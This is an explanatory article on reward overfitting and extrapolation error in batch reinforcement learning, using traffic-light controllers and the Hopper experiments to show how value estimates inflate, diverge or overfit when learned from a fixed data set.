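# Reward overfitting in batch reinforcement learning and its regularisation with surrogate rewards

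## Learning from a fixed batch of data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards, usually by trial and error. In batch reinforcement learning, also known as offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience and no further contact with the environment in which it will act. Reward overfitting occurs when the agent's estimates of reward fit this limited record so closely that acting on them gives worse real results. Wu, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-Augmented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Traffic Signal Optimization*, used the term for a decline they saw while training traffic-light controllers on recorded data.

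### A traffic light as an agent

The state is the description of the traffic that the controller receives at the start of each signal cycle, such as queue lengths, speeds or vehicle positions. The action is the controller's choice for the coming cycle. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the action is a duration for every phase, where a phase is one combination of red and green signals at the junction. They had the agent fix all the durations in advance so that drivers could see a countdown, and because the city's existing controllers already take durations as input. The reward is a number that scores the result. Here it is the negative of the vehicles' waiting time averaged over the cycle, so less waiting means more reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

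One entry in the record, a transition, holds four items: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.

A long green on the main road may look excellent for one cycle while a queue builds up in the side street. The agent therefore has to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three cycles with rewards of −40, −30 and −20 give a return of −40 − 27 − 16.2 = −83.2. With γ = 0, only the −40 would count. An endless run of cycles with a reward of −20 each has a return of −200 at γ = 0.9.

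### Values and how an agent learns them

Many methods do not search for a good policy directly. They first estimate a value function, Q(s,a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Anyone who knew the values under the best possible policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest Q in each state. Those optimal values satisfy a recursive condition, the Bellman equation, which in its simplest form reads

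Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. If chance affects the traffic, the right-hand side is an average over possible next states. An algorithm called Q-learning turns the equation into an update: it takes one transition, computes the right-hand side (the target) and moves the current estimate of Q(s,a) some way towards it.

The target itself contains an estimate, Q(s′,a′). Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a corridor of three cells, a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. In the first run only the last cell acquires a value, 1. In the second run the middle cell gets 0.9, the last cell's value multiplied by γ, and in the third the first cell gets 0.81. Each update uses information from only one step ahead, but after three runs the first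 cell's value reflects the reward. The alternative is to wait until a run has ended and add up the rewards actually received. This doesn't rely on other estimates, but it is often much less efficient because whole runs vary so much. In problems small enough for the agent to keep a separate entry for every state-action pair, Q-learning converges to the optimal values provided that it visits every pair infinitely often and reduces its step size properly. A fixed batch of data can't meet the requirement of infinite visits for pairs that are missing from it.

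A table with one entry per pair soon becomes impossible anyway. Five queue sensors with twenty readings each already make 3.2 million states. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared gap between Q(s,a) and its target. The network can then apply what it has learned from one traffic situation to a similar one. It also outputs a value for every possible pair, including those missing from the record, and correcting one value shifts others, including the targets. A common remedy is to compute the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network. Murphy warns that learning can become unstable when function approximation and bootstrapping are combined with data from a policy other than the one being learned, a combination known as the deadly triad. Batch learning with neural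 networks normally has all three. In a classic seven-state example of the instability, the weights grow without limit even though every reward is zero and the formula can represent the correct answer exactly.

Phase durations are continuous, so the agent cannot compare Q for every possible action. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by learning two functions. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy, which outputs an action for a given state. In the variant that Wu and colleagues built on, training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate, and the critic's target uses the estimated value of the actor's action in place of the maximum over all actions. Reward information reaches the actor only through the critic, so if the critic overestimates the value of some duration, the actor will shift towards it.

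### Online, off-policy and batch learning

The main kinds of reinforcement learning differ in where their transitions come from. In classic online learning, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the agent acts with its current policy and learns from the new data. Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies. Typically the agent trains on a buffer of all its past experience while continuing to add to it. In batch learning, the agent trains on data collected once and does not interact with the environment until training is over. An off-policy method can be run this way by filling its buffer with old records and setting the number of new trials to zero, but Levine and colleagues say that many such methods then learn poorly.

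The word "batch" has caused some confusion because it can also describe a method that uses one batch of data, updates its policy and then gathers another. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word for that reason and uses only the term "offline learning". Wu and colleagues use "batch" in the strict sense, with no further interaction during training.

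Medicine is an obvious case for learning only from a fixed batch of data. Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold long records of treatments and their outcomes. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to a wider class of cases where people are part of the environment, such as online education and recommendation systems. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so an agent would have to experiment on real students or customers, who would be exposed to the poor decisions it makes early in training.

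In traffic signal control, a faithful simulator is expensive and may run too slowly, and a city will not always let an agent experiment on its streets. Data can also arrive slowly. A controller that decides only whether to keep or change the current phase produces a transition every 1 to 10 seconds, but one that acts once per cycle may produce a transition only every 100 to 200 seconds on a major avenue, or 9 to 18 in half an hour of rush-hour traffic.

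### What the record can contain

The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, human experts and previously trained agents as the usual ones. For a traffic light, it may be the timetable the city has been using. Often nobody knows exactly what the behaviour policy was.

The behaviour policy determines the data support, which is the set of state-action pairs that could have been recorded. Jiang and Xie state that a new policy can be evaluated by reweighting recorded runs only if, wherever it might take an action, the behaviour policy had a nonzero probability of taking that action too. A strict timetable is close to the worst case because it sets the same durations whatever the queues look like, so the record contains only one action for each state and no direct evidence about any other.

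An action can be inside the behaviour policy's support and still appear rarely or never in the batch. Suppose the policy chooses an extended green in one cycle out of a hundred. A batch of fifty cycles will then contain no extended green about 60 per cent of the time, and most of the other batches of that size will contain just one.

### Overfitting and regularisation

Overfitting is an older idea that comes from ordinary prediction. If a model that predicts queue length from the day and the hour is flexible enough, it will eventually reproduce one-off events, such as the queue behind a lorry that broke down one Tuesday in March. Its error on the training data keeps falling while its error on other days rises. The standard check is to test the model on held-out data, and this works very well for prediction. By the bound that Jiang and Xie quote, 1,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate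 a classifier's error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The check relies on the new cases resembling the old ones, but a policy that sets different green times produces different traffic from that in the record, as intended.

Regularisation is any term or constraint added to training to make the result depend less on chance patterns in the data. A simple form minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. In batch reinforcement learning, the added term or constraint may instead keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, or lower the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly. Surrogate reward clipping, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a capped local reward to the true objective.

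### Two uses of "reward overfitting"

Wu and colleagues started from the observation that, during training, off-policy methods learn something useful from a batch at first but may later become unstable, and performance can fall. An agent with access to the street would see the effects of its mistakes and revise its estimates. A batch agent cannot, and in their words "overfitting may occur when an RL agent keeps optimizing its objective". Overfitting here refers to worsening waiting times under the learned policy rather than error on held-out records.

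Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use the term "reward overfitting" differently. They study language models trained on human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers and a reward model, a learned function that predicts reward, is fitted to the comparisons. By reward overfitting they mean that this model's error on held-out comparisons can rise after a single pass through the training data, which can happen even without a policy. They use "reward overoptimisation" for the case where a policy trained against the reward model first gains true reward and then loses it. The decline that Wu and colleagues describe is closer in shape to Zhu and colleagues' overoptimisation than to their overfitting. The traffic controllers had no reward model fitted to human comparisons, since their reward came from measured waiting times. In some versions, though, Wu and colleagues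 trained a network on those measurements to predict the average reward within each phase, and its predictions replaced the measured reward in the critic's target.

Part of the trouble is that "reward" can refer to several different objects, and a small data set can spoil each of them separately.

One source of error is averaging noisy rewards over too few samples. Suppose the record contains two cycles with a long green for the side street, both from unusually quiet evenings, with an average reward of −8 where the long-run average would be −30. The agent will overrate the action. More recordings of the same action would correct the error without any change to the algorithm. Wu and colleagues report high variance in their waiting-time estimates, which they attribute to random traffic and to states made up of many measurements.

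A value function can be wrong even if every recorded reward is exact. Suppose the best achievable reward at a junction is −20 per cycle, so that with a discount factor of 0.9 the correct value is −200. If the network assigns −100 to a phase duration that nobody has tried, the maximum in the Bellman update selects it, and the target for the preceding recorded action becomes −20 + 0.9 × (−100) = −110 instead of −200.

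The remaining object is a learned reward model. A city without sensors for waiting time might ask its engineers which of two video clips shows better traffic flow, then fit a function to their answers. The reward is then itself a prediction, and it may be wrong even for actions that appear thousands of times in the traffic record if the engineers compared few clips of them. Held-out comparisons can reveal such an error before anyone trains a policy.

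Wu and colleagues named the problem after the reward, but their remedy is meant "to constrain the learning of the value function". They also connect the decline to extrapolation error, the unrealistic values that a learned function gives to actions absent or rare in the data. So they mainly suspect the value function. But it was trained on noisy waiting times, and in some versions on a network's predictions of reward, so a bad estimate could have originated in the value function, the waiting times or the predicted rewards.

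## How estimates from a small batch become too high and spread

An overestimate does little harm until an agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. A single decision with no later rewards is enough to show the effect.

### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose an agent has to choose one of eleven slot machines, called arms, and every play pays either 1 or 0. The record holds 1,000 plays of arm A, with an average payout of 0.6, and only one play of each of the other ten arms, which all have a true mean of 0.5. An agent that picks the highest recorded average will choose A only if all ten single plays paid 0, which has probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. With probability 0.999, at least one of the poorer arms has a recorded average of 1, and the agent chooses it. The agent then expects a payout of 1 but will get 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it could have had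 from A.

Each arm's recorded average is unbiased. If an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimate from a single play is correct on average. About five of the ten arms will look worthless, and those underestimates are as large as the overestimates. They don't cancel out, because the agent acts only on the highest estimate. This choice creates the bias, which gets worse as the number of poorly sampled arms rises. With one such arm the agent would choose the wrong arm half the time, and with three it would do so seven times in eight. A traffic controller that sets phase durations on a continuous scale can have arbitrarily many poorly sampled options.

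The same thing holds in general. Let Q(a) be the true value of action a and Q̂(a) an estimate that is right on average. Then

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max Q(a)

where both maxima run over the actions and E is the average over all the data sets that the agent might have received. The proof takes one step. Whatever the data, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, so its average is at least that action's true value. In the slot-machine example the left side is 0.9996 and the right side is 0.6. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, derive the inequality for value functions and note that the gap is strictly positive when the errors for different actions are only weakly correlated. It also grows with the variance of the errors. If every estimate were off by the same amount, the agent would still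 pick the best action.

If ten phase durations all have a true value of −200, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate will average about −169. Choosing the duration with that estimate does no harm in itself, since all ten are equally good. But Q-learning also uses the highest estimate in the target for the previous action. With a reward of −20 and γ = 0.9, that target becomes −20 + 0.9 × (−169), or about −172, when the correct value is −200. The agent therefore overrates the earlier action, even if the record contains thousands of examples of it.

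This can also happen outside batch learning. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes it in agents that keep collecting data. The greedy choice favours actions whose estimates contain positive noise, and early errors then reinforce themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a problem peculiar to fixed batches, where the selected action may not appear in the data at all. There may then be no evidence about that action, not even the weak evidence that a single play gave about each poor arm.

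### Where extrapolation error comes from

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for this problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The error arises when an update uses the value of an action a′ in the next state s′, but the pair (s′,a′) is rare in the batch or missing from it. They attribute it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

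Absent data is the simplest case. If the batch contains nothing close to (s′,a′), the network's output there depends entirely on how it generalises from other pairs, and the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Fujimoto and colleagues give a noise-free example with two states and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and every other combination earns 0. The batch consists of two transitions from optimal behaviour: action 1 in the first state, which leads to the second, and action 0 in the second state, which leads back. They apply an older method that estimates an action's value in one state from recorded uses of the same action in other states. Since each action appears only once, the method gives it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, action 1 gets 5.26 and action 0 gets 4.74.

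Both figures are correct for the recorded pairs, but 5.26 is higher, so the agent also chooses action 1 in the second state, where that action gives no reward. The agent has learned a bad policy from data that contain only optimal behaviour.

In that method the updates use only recorded actions, so the wrong values never get into the targets. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over both actions. If it generalised in the same way, the value of action 1 would satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9Q, which gives 10. That is nearly twice the correct value, even though the batch records action 1's reward and next state perfectly.

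Model bias concerns actions that do appear in the batch. When chance affects what happens next, the agent has to use the frequencies in the batch in place of the true probabilities. Suppose an extended green clears the side street half the time, but the batch contains only two uses of it and the street cleared both times. The agent will treat a clear street as certain. One record of a state-action pair is enough to show where it leads in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the frequencies may match the true probabilities only in the limit of infinite data.

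Training mismatch can arise even when the data are sufficient. Training reduces the squared error averaged over the batch, so the most common state-action pairs count most. If the new policy favours actions that make up 1 per cent of the batch, errors on those actions get about 1 per cent of the weight in that average. The designer can give those transitions more weight, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this fails if the batch doesn't contain the pairs the new policy prefers.

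When an agent keeps a table of values, Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of a different problem from the real one. In that problem, the next states follow the batch's frequencies, and any unrecorded action ends the run at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. A traffic controller's rewards are all negative, so if its table starts at zero, every untried duration looks better than every recorded one. A neural network's value for an untried duration depends instead on its initial weights and on what it has since learned about other durations.

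They also show that the error at a state-action pair equals the discrepancy between true and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by reward and later value, plus the discounted average error of the pairs that follow it. A policy can therefore avoid extrapolation error even if the batch lacks many pairs, as long as the policy never reaches them. In a deterministic environment, the error is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the policy uses only recorded pairs. Their algorithm, BCQ, builds on this result.

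### How an error travels

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, state the dependence on later errors as a recursion for Q-learning. They write ζₖ(s,a) for the total error after k rounds of updating, meaning the distance between the current estimate and the true optimal value. They write δₖ(s,a) for the new error that round k introduces, which is the distance between the new estimate and the exact Bellman target computed from the previous round's estimates. Then

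ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and the average over possible next states s′. The estimate misses its target by δ, and the target misses the true value by at most γ times the largest expected error one step later. Training pushes δ down for the pairs in the batch. Nothing pushes it down for the missing pairs, but the maximum covers those too.

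Errors spread backwards in the same way as the reward in Murphy's corridor, which moved back one cell in each run until it reached the first. Suppose that the highest estimate in some traffic state is too high by 100. With γ = 0.9, an update makes the estimate for the recorded action that leads there too high by 90. If that action now has the highest estimate in its own state, the estimate for the action before it becomes too high by 81. If the same happens at each earlier step, the excess ten steps back is still about 35, or about 90 with γ = 0.99. Designers choose a high discount factor so that the agent takes distant rewards into account, but it also preserves more of the error from distant states.

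If each round adds an error of at most δ, the total error is at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99. Kumar and colleagues' bound on the loss in real performance contains a larger factor, γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 and 9,900 for the same discount factors. Both bounds describe the worst case and treat errors in either direction alike, but choosing the maximum makes the errors tend upward.

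They also mapped how errors spread in a small grid. The agent had to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the policy that collected the data headed for the bottom-right and only occasionally moved at random. Standard updates spread large errors from the part of the grid with little data to the part with plenty. The estimate for a well-covered state can therefore be poor if the route that looks best from there passes through states that the data hardly cover.

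In the grid, missing data and the spread of errors occur together. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a task modelled on a combination lock. The lock is a row of states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The data covered the lock evenly, with no state-action pair missing. Park and colleagues trained two versions of Q-learning with neural networks on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One version used one-step targets. The other added up 64 recorded rewards before it used an estimate, so information from the end of the lock passed through 64 times fewer estimates on its way back.

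Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, as expected from the recursion. Larger networks and slower learning gave little or no improvement. Errors can evidently accumulate along a chain of estimates even without extrapolation to unrecorded actions.

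Longer targets introduce a different error. A 64-step target includes the rewards of whatever actions followed in the record. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* that this makes a good action look worse than it is when poor ones followed it, because the agent would not have repeated the poor ones.

### When the error feeds itself

Extrapolation errors can build up without limit only if new errors get larger as the estimates do. Discounting shrinks an old error at every step, so if the new errors stay below a fixed size, their discounted sum is also bounded. The recursion alone therefore doesn't imply the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) that these errors "compound geometrically across the planning horizon".

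Fakoor and colleagues describe a cycle that can make value estimates too high. The estimates for unrecorded actions have the largest variance, so the policy tends to choose one whose estimate happens to be much too high. That estimate goes into the target for a recorded action, and training raises the recorded action's estimate to match. The network uses the same weights for both actions, so its estimate for the unrecorded action rises too, which makes the next target even higher. The batch has no data on the unrecorded action to correct this.

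A one-state example shows when the cycle runs away. A recorded action earns a reward of 0 and leads back to the same state. There is also an action that nobody has tried, and because of the way the network generalises, its output for that action is always 1.05 times its output for the recorded one. Suppose that the untried action also earns nothing and leads back to the same state, so that the true value of both is 0. If the recorded action's estimate starts at some small positive number, the maximum picks the untried action, and each full update gives

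new estimate = 0 + γ × 1.05 × old estimate

With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 1.0395, so each update raises the estimate by about 4 per cent. After 100 updates the estimate is about 48 times its starting value, although the agent has never received any reward. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 0.945 and the estimate shrinks towards zero, the correct value. The estimate grows when γ is above about 0.952 and shrinks when it is below. Smaller update steps slow the growth at γ = 0.99 but do not stop it.

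If the starting value is negative, the error dies out even at γ = 0.99, whereas a positive error of the same size grows. When the recorded action starts at −1, the untried one starts at −1.05, so the maximum is the recorded action's value and the multiplier is just γ.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found this mechanism in real networks and named it self-excitation. They compare how far an update to a recorded pair moves the network's output for that pair with how far it moves the output for the pair in the target. If the movement for the target pair, multiplied by γ, is larger than the movement for the recorded pair, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. In the one-state example, this means comparing γ × 1.05 with 1. For a whole batch, Yue and colleagues put the movements into a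 matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue is positive.

The check predicted their experiments well. Training runs with larger discount factors had positive eigenvalues and diverged. In one run, they fitted a line to the inverse of the estimates between steps 450 and 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, where the network's outputs did break down. The estimates don't always grow exponentially as they do in the example. With Adam, a widely used training procedure, the estimates of a three-layer network grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps. Their theory leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that most practical methods use for their targets, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts how often such methods will fail.

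They also found that during divergence the policy moved to untried actions at the edge of the allowed range. An ordinary network becomes nearly linear far from its data, so a small change in its output at a recorded point can cause a much larger change at a distant point, about 4.5 times as large in one of their illustrations. For a traffic controller, the edge of the range would be the shortest or longest green light it can set.

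Estimates can also settle at a wrong level without exploding. At a junction where every action earns −20 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is −200. If the network's output for an untried duration is always 0.95 times its output for the recorded one, the untried duration looks slightly better because both outputs are negative. Repeated updates then bring the recorded action's estimate to −20/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about −138. This estimate is stable and the training loss can be low, even though the estimate is about 62 too high.

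An overestimate changes what the agent does only if it changes the ranking of actions the policy can reach. Fakoor and colleagues observe that adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the choice there unchanged. An overestimate for an untried action is also harmless in that state if the action still ranks below a well-recorded one, or if the policy never finds it. Maximisation selects for the errors that do change the ranking of reachable actions.

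### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2019 with experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to learn to hop forward. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second, starting from random weights, learned from the data without acting in the simulator. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

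In the "final buffer" experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, so that the record would contain a wide variety of states and actions. The second agent then trained on the complete record. In the "concurrent" experiment, both agents trained at the same time from the same growing record, which the first agent filled using less noise. In the "imitation" experiment, the first agent had finished training and acted as an expert, and the second received a million of its transitions. The experts were the best five of fifteen trained agents.

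Every 5,000 steps, they ran the second agent's current policy for ten episodes to measure its real return. They also compared the critic's estimates with true values, which they obtained by running the current policy from 100 recorded state-action pairs and adding up the discounted rewards.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. With the varied data of the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable. With expert data, it soon began to choose actions that the expert would not have taken, its estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. Expert data show the results of good actions but contain little evidence that the alternatives are worse.

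The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and identical data, so neither the quality nor the amount of data can explain the difference in their results. The second agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. The data followed the first agent's policy as it changed, but had no such connection to the second agent's policy. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that different initial policies were enough to produce a damaging extrapolation error.

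The experiments don't show how much absent data, model bias and training mismatch each contributed to the damage. DDPG can sometimes learn from a fixed batch. On two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, it succeeded with only 5,000 random steps, which were enough to cover the possible states and actions. The failure also occurs with SAC, another actor-critic method. When Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert data from a simulated runner, its real returns were negative but its value estimates were very large and positive, and adding data did not remove the discrepancy.

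Later work has separately confirmed parts of this explanation. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the recorded actions in Hopper with the actions that a learned value function rated highest. The recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the maximum possible size, and the highest-valued ones 0.95. On three other data sets, one for a simulated hand and two for mazes, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the highest-valued ones 0.98 or 0.99. The targets in this test used only recorded actions, so no overestimate of an untried action could feed back into them. Extrapolation alone was enough to put the highest-valued actions at the edge of the range. Yue and colleagues had found that layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, prevents divergence. Adding it here lowered the Hopper figure only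 from 0.95 to 0.94, so a network whose values no longer diverge can still give the highest values to actions for which it has no data.

Inflated estimates have also appeared outside simulated locomotion tasks. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) trained SAC on a fixed record of a robot's interactions with people. The recorded episodes had an average return of −1.36, but the method estimated the value at the start of an episode at about 2.24, even using the training step in each run where the estimate came closest to the recorded return. Some of the gap could be genuine improvement, because the recorded return measures the behaviour in the data rather than the new policy's own results.

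## Whether the decline is overfitting

A policy that improves at first and then gets worse as training continues looks overfitted, and Wu and colleagues called this overfitting. Others have argued that the resemblance is superficial. Experiments can check whether the decline behaves like ordinary statistical overfitting, which shrinks as the data set grows, gets worse with longer training and raises the error on held-out data.

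### The effect of more data

Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on HalfCheetah expert data sets of several sizes. Larger data sets did not fix the inflated estimates and negative returns, so they concluded that the problem only "resembles overfitting". Levine and colleagues reproduce the curves and describe a return that first improves and then falls sharply, which they call an "unlearning" effect. They consider it distinct from classic statistical overfitting because it persisted with more data.

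This result makes sampling noise an unlikely cause. But extra data from the same expert mostly repeat the same actions. If the expert never makes a certain movement, a million transitions contain no more evidence about it than a thousand do. Levine and colleagues also point out that training evaluates the value function only at recorded states, so the unfamiliar part of the input is always the action, and recording more states does little to change that.

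Kumar and colleagues also compared data sets of one million transitions each from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. TD3, a standard actor-critic method, often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. A random policy gives every action the same probability, so the new policy cannot prefer an action outside the data. Since the amount of data was the same, the variety of the recorded actions mattered.

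*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), describes a failure that does behave like ordinary overfitting. Their agent uses its data to estimate how the environment works and then computes the best policy for that estimated model. In random problems with ten states and two actions, they gave it 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of a random policy. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the agent did better if it planned with a lower one, and the best planning value rose as the number of runs increased. A lower discount factor works as a regulariser because it reduces the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal. With 95 per cent confidence, the part of the loss that comes from sampling error is at most

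2R/(1 − g)² × √(log(40·S·A·N) / 2n)

where g is the planning discount factor, R the largest reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and N the number of policies that could be optimal at g. The agent has n samples of every state-action pair. Four times as many samples halve the bound. In an expert's record, however, n is zero for some pairs no matter how long the record is, and the formula then gives no limit at all.

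More data can fail to help even when the data cover the task well. In 2025 Park and colleagues trained four standard batch methods on between one million and one billion transitions from simulated robot tasks. They excluded goals that might require generalisation beyond the data, and showed that the methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policy. Even with a billion transitions, no method solved all four tasks, and success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but were not enough. Park and colleagues mainly blame the number of steps over which errors in the targets accumulate, but also the difficulty of learning a policy for such long tasks. Errors in the targets can't be the whole explanation, because one of the methods only imitates recorded actions and has no value function.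 The study found a plateau across data sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about a policy that gets worse during training.

### Training time and held-out error

The case for overfitting comes largely from *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, by Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019). They measured the gap between a value estimate and its target, known as the Bellman error or temporal-difference (TD) error. Held-out TD errors from two training runs are hard to compare because each run produces its own targets. Fu and colleagues therefore saved the sequence of value functions from one normal run, then fitted the targets from that sequence again with different amounts of data. They used eight small problems, including grid mazes and a pendulum, for which they could compute the expected error exactly.

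More data gave a lower error on this test, faster learning and higher final returns, as would be expected from ordinary overfitting. When the number of updates was varied, with 32 transitions collected per round, an intermediate number worked best. With too many updates, the agent could learn quickly at first and then overfit. TD3's performance decayed in the same way on HalfCheetah and Hopper when its replay buffer held only 20,000 transitions and it made more updates per simulator step. Value estimates diverged in only 0.9 per cent of the experiments with function approximation.

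They then measured how much ideal early stopping could gain. In each round they trained the network to convergence, then went back to the intermediate version with the lowest true error or the highest real return. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it indicates the best that a stopping rule could achieve. Returns rose only modestly. They claim "huge benefits" in the paper's conclusion, but their own description of the results doesn't support that. Larger networks also did better than small ones despite the overfitting, so the usual remedy of a simpler model would have made things worse. Unlike a batch agent, these agents kept receiving new data.

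Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, came closer to batch learning. They saved the data from one SAC agent and replayed them to new SAC agents, which made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per transition. On a task with a simulated swimming fish, more updates led to worse returns, even when the data were shuffled beforehand. More updates generally lowered the TD error on the training data and raised it on held-out data, the classic sign of overfitting. The difference between the estimated values of the policy's actions and those of the recorded actions stayed about the same, so overestimation of untried actions does not seem to be the whole explanation there.

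Li and colleagues also checked whether held-out error could identify the best number of updates. They ranked the four settings by real return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), so a random choice would average 2.5. On the fish task, choosing the setting with the lowest held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, compared with 2.22 to 2.44 for three other measures. Over seven tasks the advantage was small, with an average rank of 1.61 compared with 1.70 to 1.82, and standard errors of about 0.05. Li and colleagues caution that the apparent overfitting may coexist with untried actions or be caused by them. Their agents also received the saved data gradually during training.

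Held-out error can rise for a reason other than memorisation. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that continue to collect data, and varied network size and the number of transitions averaged in each update. For small networks, averaging over more transitions lowered the training error, but the held-out error levelled off or rose. Larger networks had lower training and held-out errors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were memorising the training data. Their explanation is that a small network cannot correct one value without shifting others, including those in its future targets.

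To test this, they added a second network that learned to match the first one's targets without influencing them. The second network had a high held-out error when the first was small, even if the second was much larger. When the first network was large, a smaller second network could match its targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitted to them.

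A low held-out TD error doesn't show that the values are right, either. In the earlier example, the estimate settled at about −138 instead of −200 but matched its own target exactly, so a held-out copy of the same transition would give a TD error of zero.

### Overfitting to the recorded actions

An agent can also overfit to the behaviour policy's random choices. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) studies single decisions with no later rewards, so bootstrapping cannot cause errors. For each context, such as the state of the queues, the record holds one action and its reward. The models are overparameterised, or flexible enough to fit every training example exactly.

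A value-based method fits Q to the recorded rewards and picks the action with the highest value. A policy-based method adjusts the policy directly to maximise the average of

r × π(a|x) / p

where r is the recorded reward, π(a|x) is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action a in context x, and p is the behaviour policy's probability of taking it. Dividing by p makes the average an unbiased estimate of the new policy's reward.

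Suppose that in some state a short green earns −20 and a long green −30, and that the behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5. If the record contains the short green, it contributes −20π/0.5, or −40π, to the average, where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action. This contribution is highest when the new policy never chooses the short green. If the record contains the long green, the contribution is −60π and the new policy avoids the long green instead. A sufficiently flexible policy will therefore do the opposite of whatever the record contains, and will be wrong half the time. If the rewards were positive, it would copy the record and be wrong just as often. The value-based method avoids this problem because the values −20 and −30 fit the record whichever action it contains.

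Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable at a data point if the same output is optimal there whichever action the behaviour policy took. Squared error on values is action-stable. The policy-based objective is action-stable only if the number multiplying π is positive for exactly one action. In the example, adding 25 to both rewards would meet this condition by making them 5 for the short green and −5 for the long green. In general, though, the right amount to add depends on the state, and finding it is as hard as learning the values.

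For two actions, they prove a lower bound on the policy-based method's average loss, even in the contexts it trained on. If the objective is unstable everywhere, the loss is at least the average difference between the two actions' rewards multiplied by the behaviour policy's smallest action probability. In the example, this is 10 × 0.5 = 5 per decision. The bound rises as the behaviour policy becomes more random, whereas random data helped in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, so the two failures have different causes.

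They also prove that the loss can persist with unlimited data. A policy that follows the closest recorded context can lose half the range of rewards even when the rewards have no noise. This weakens the argument from Kumar and colleagues' data-size test, because some overfitting evidently does not shrink with more data.

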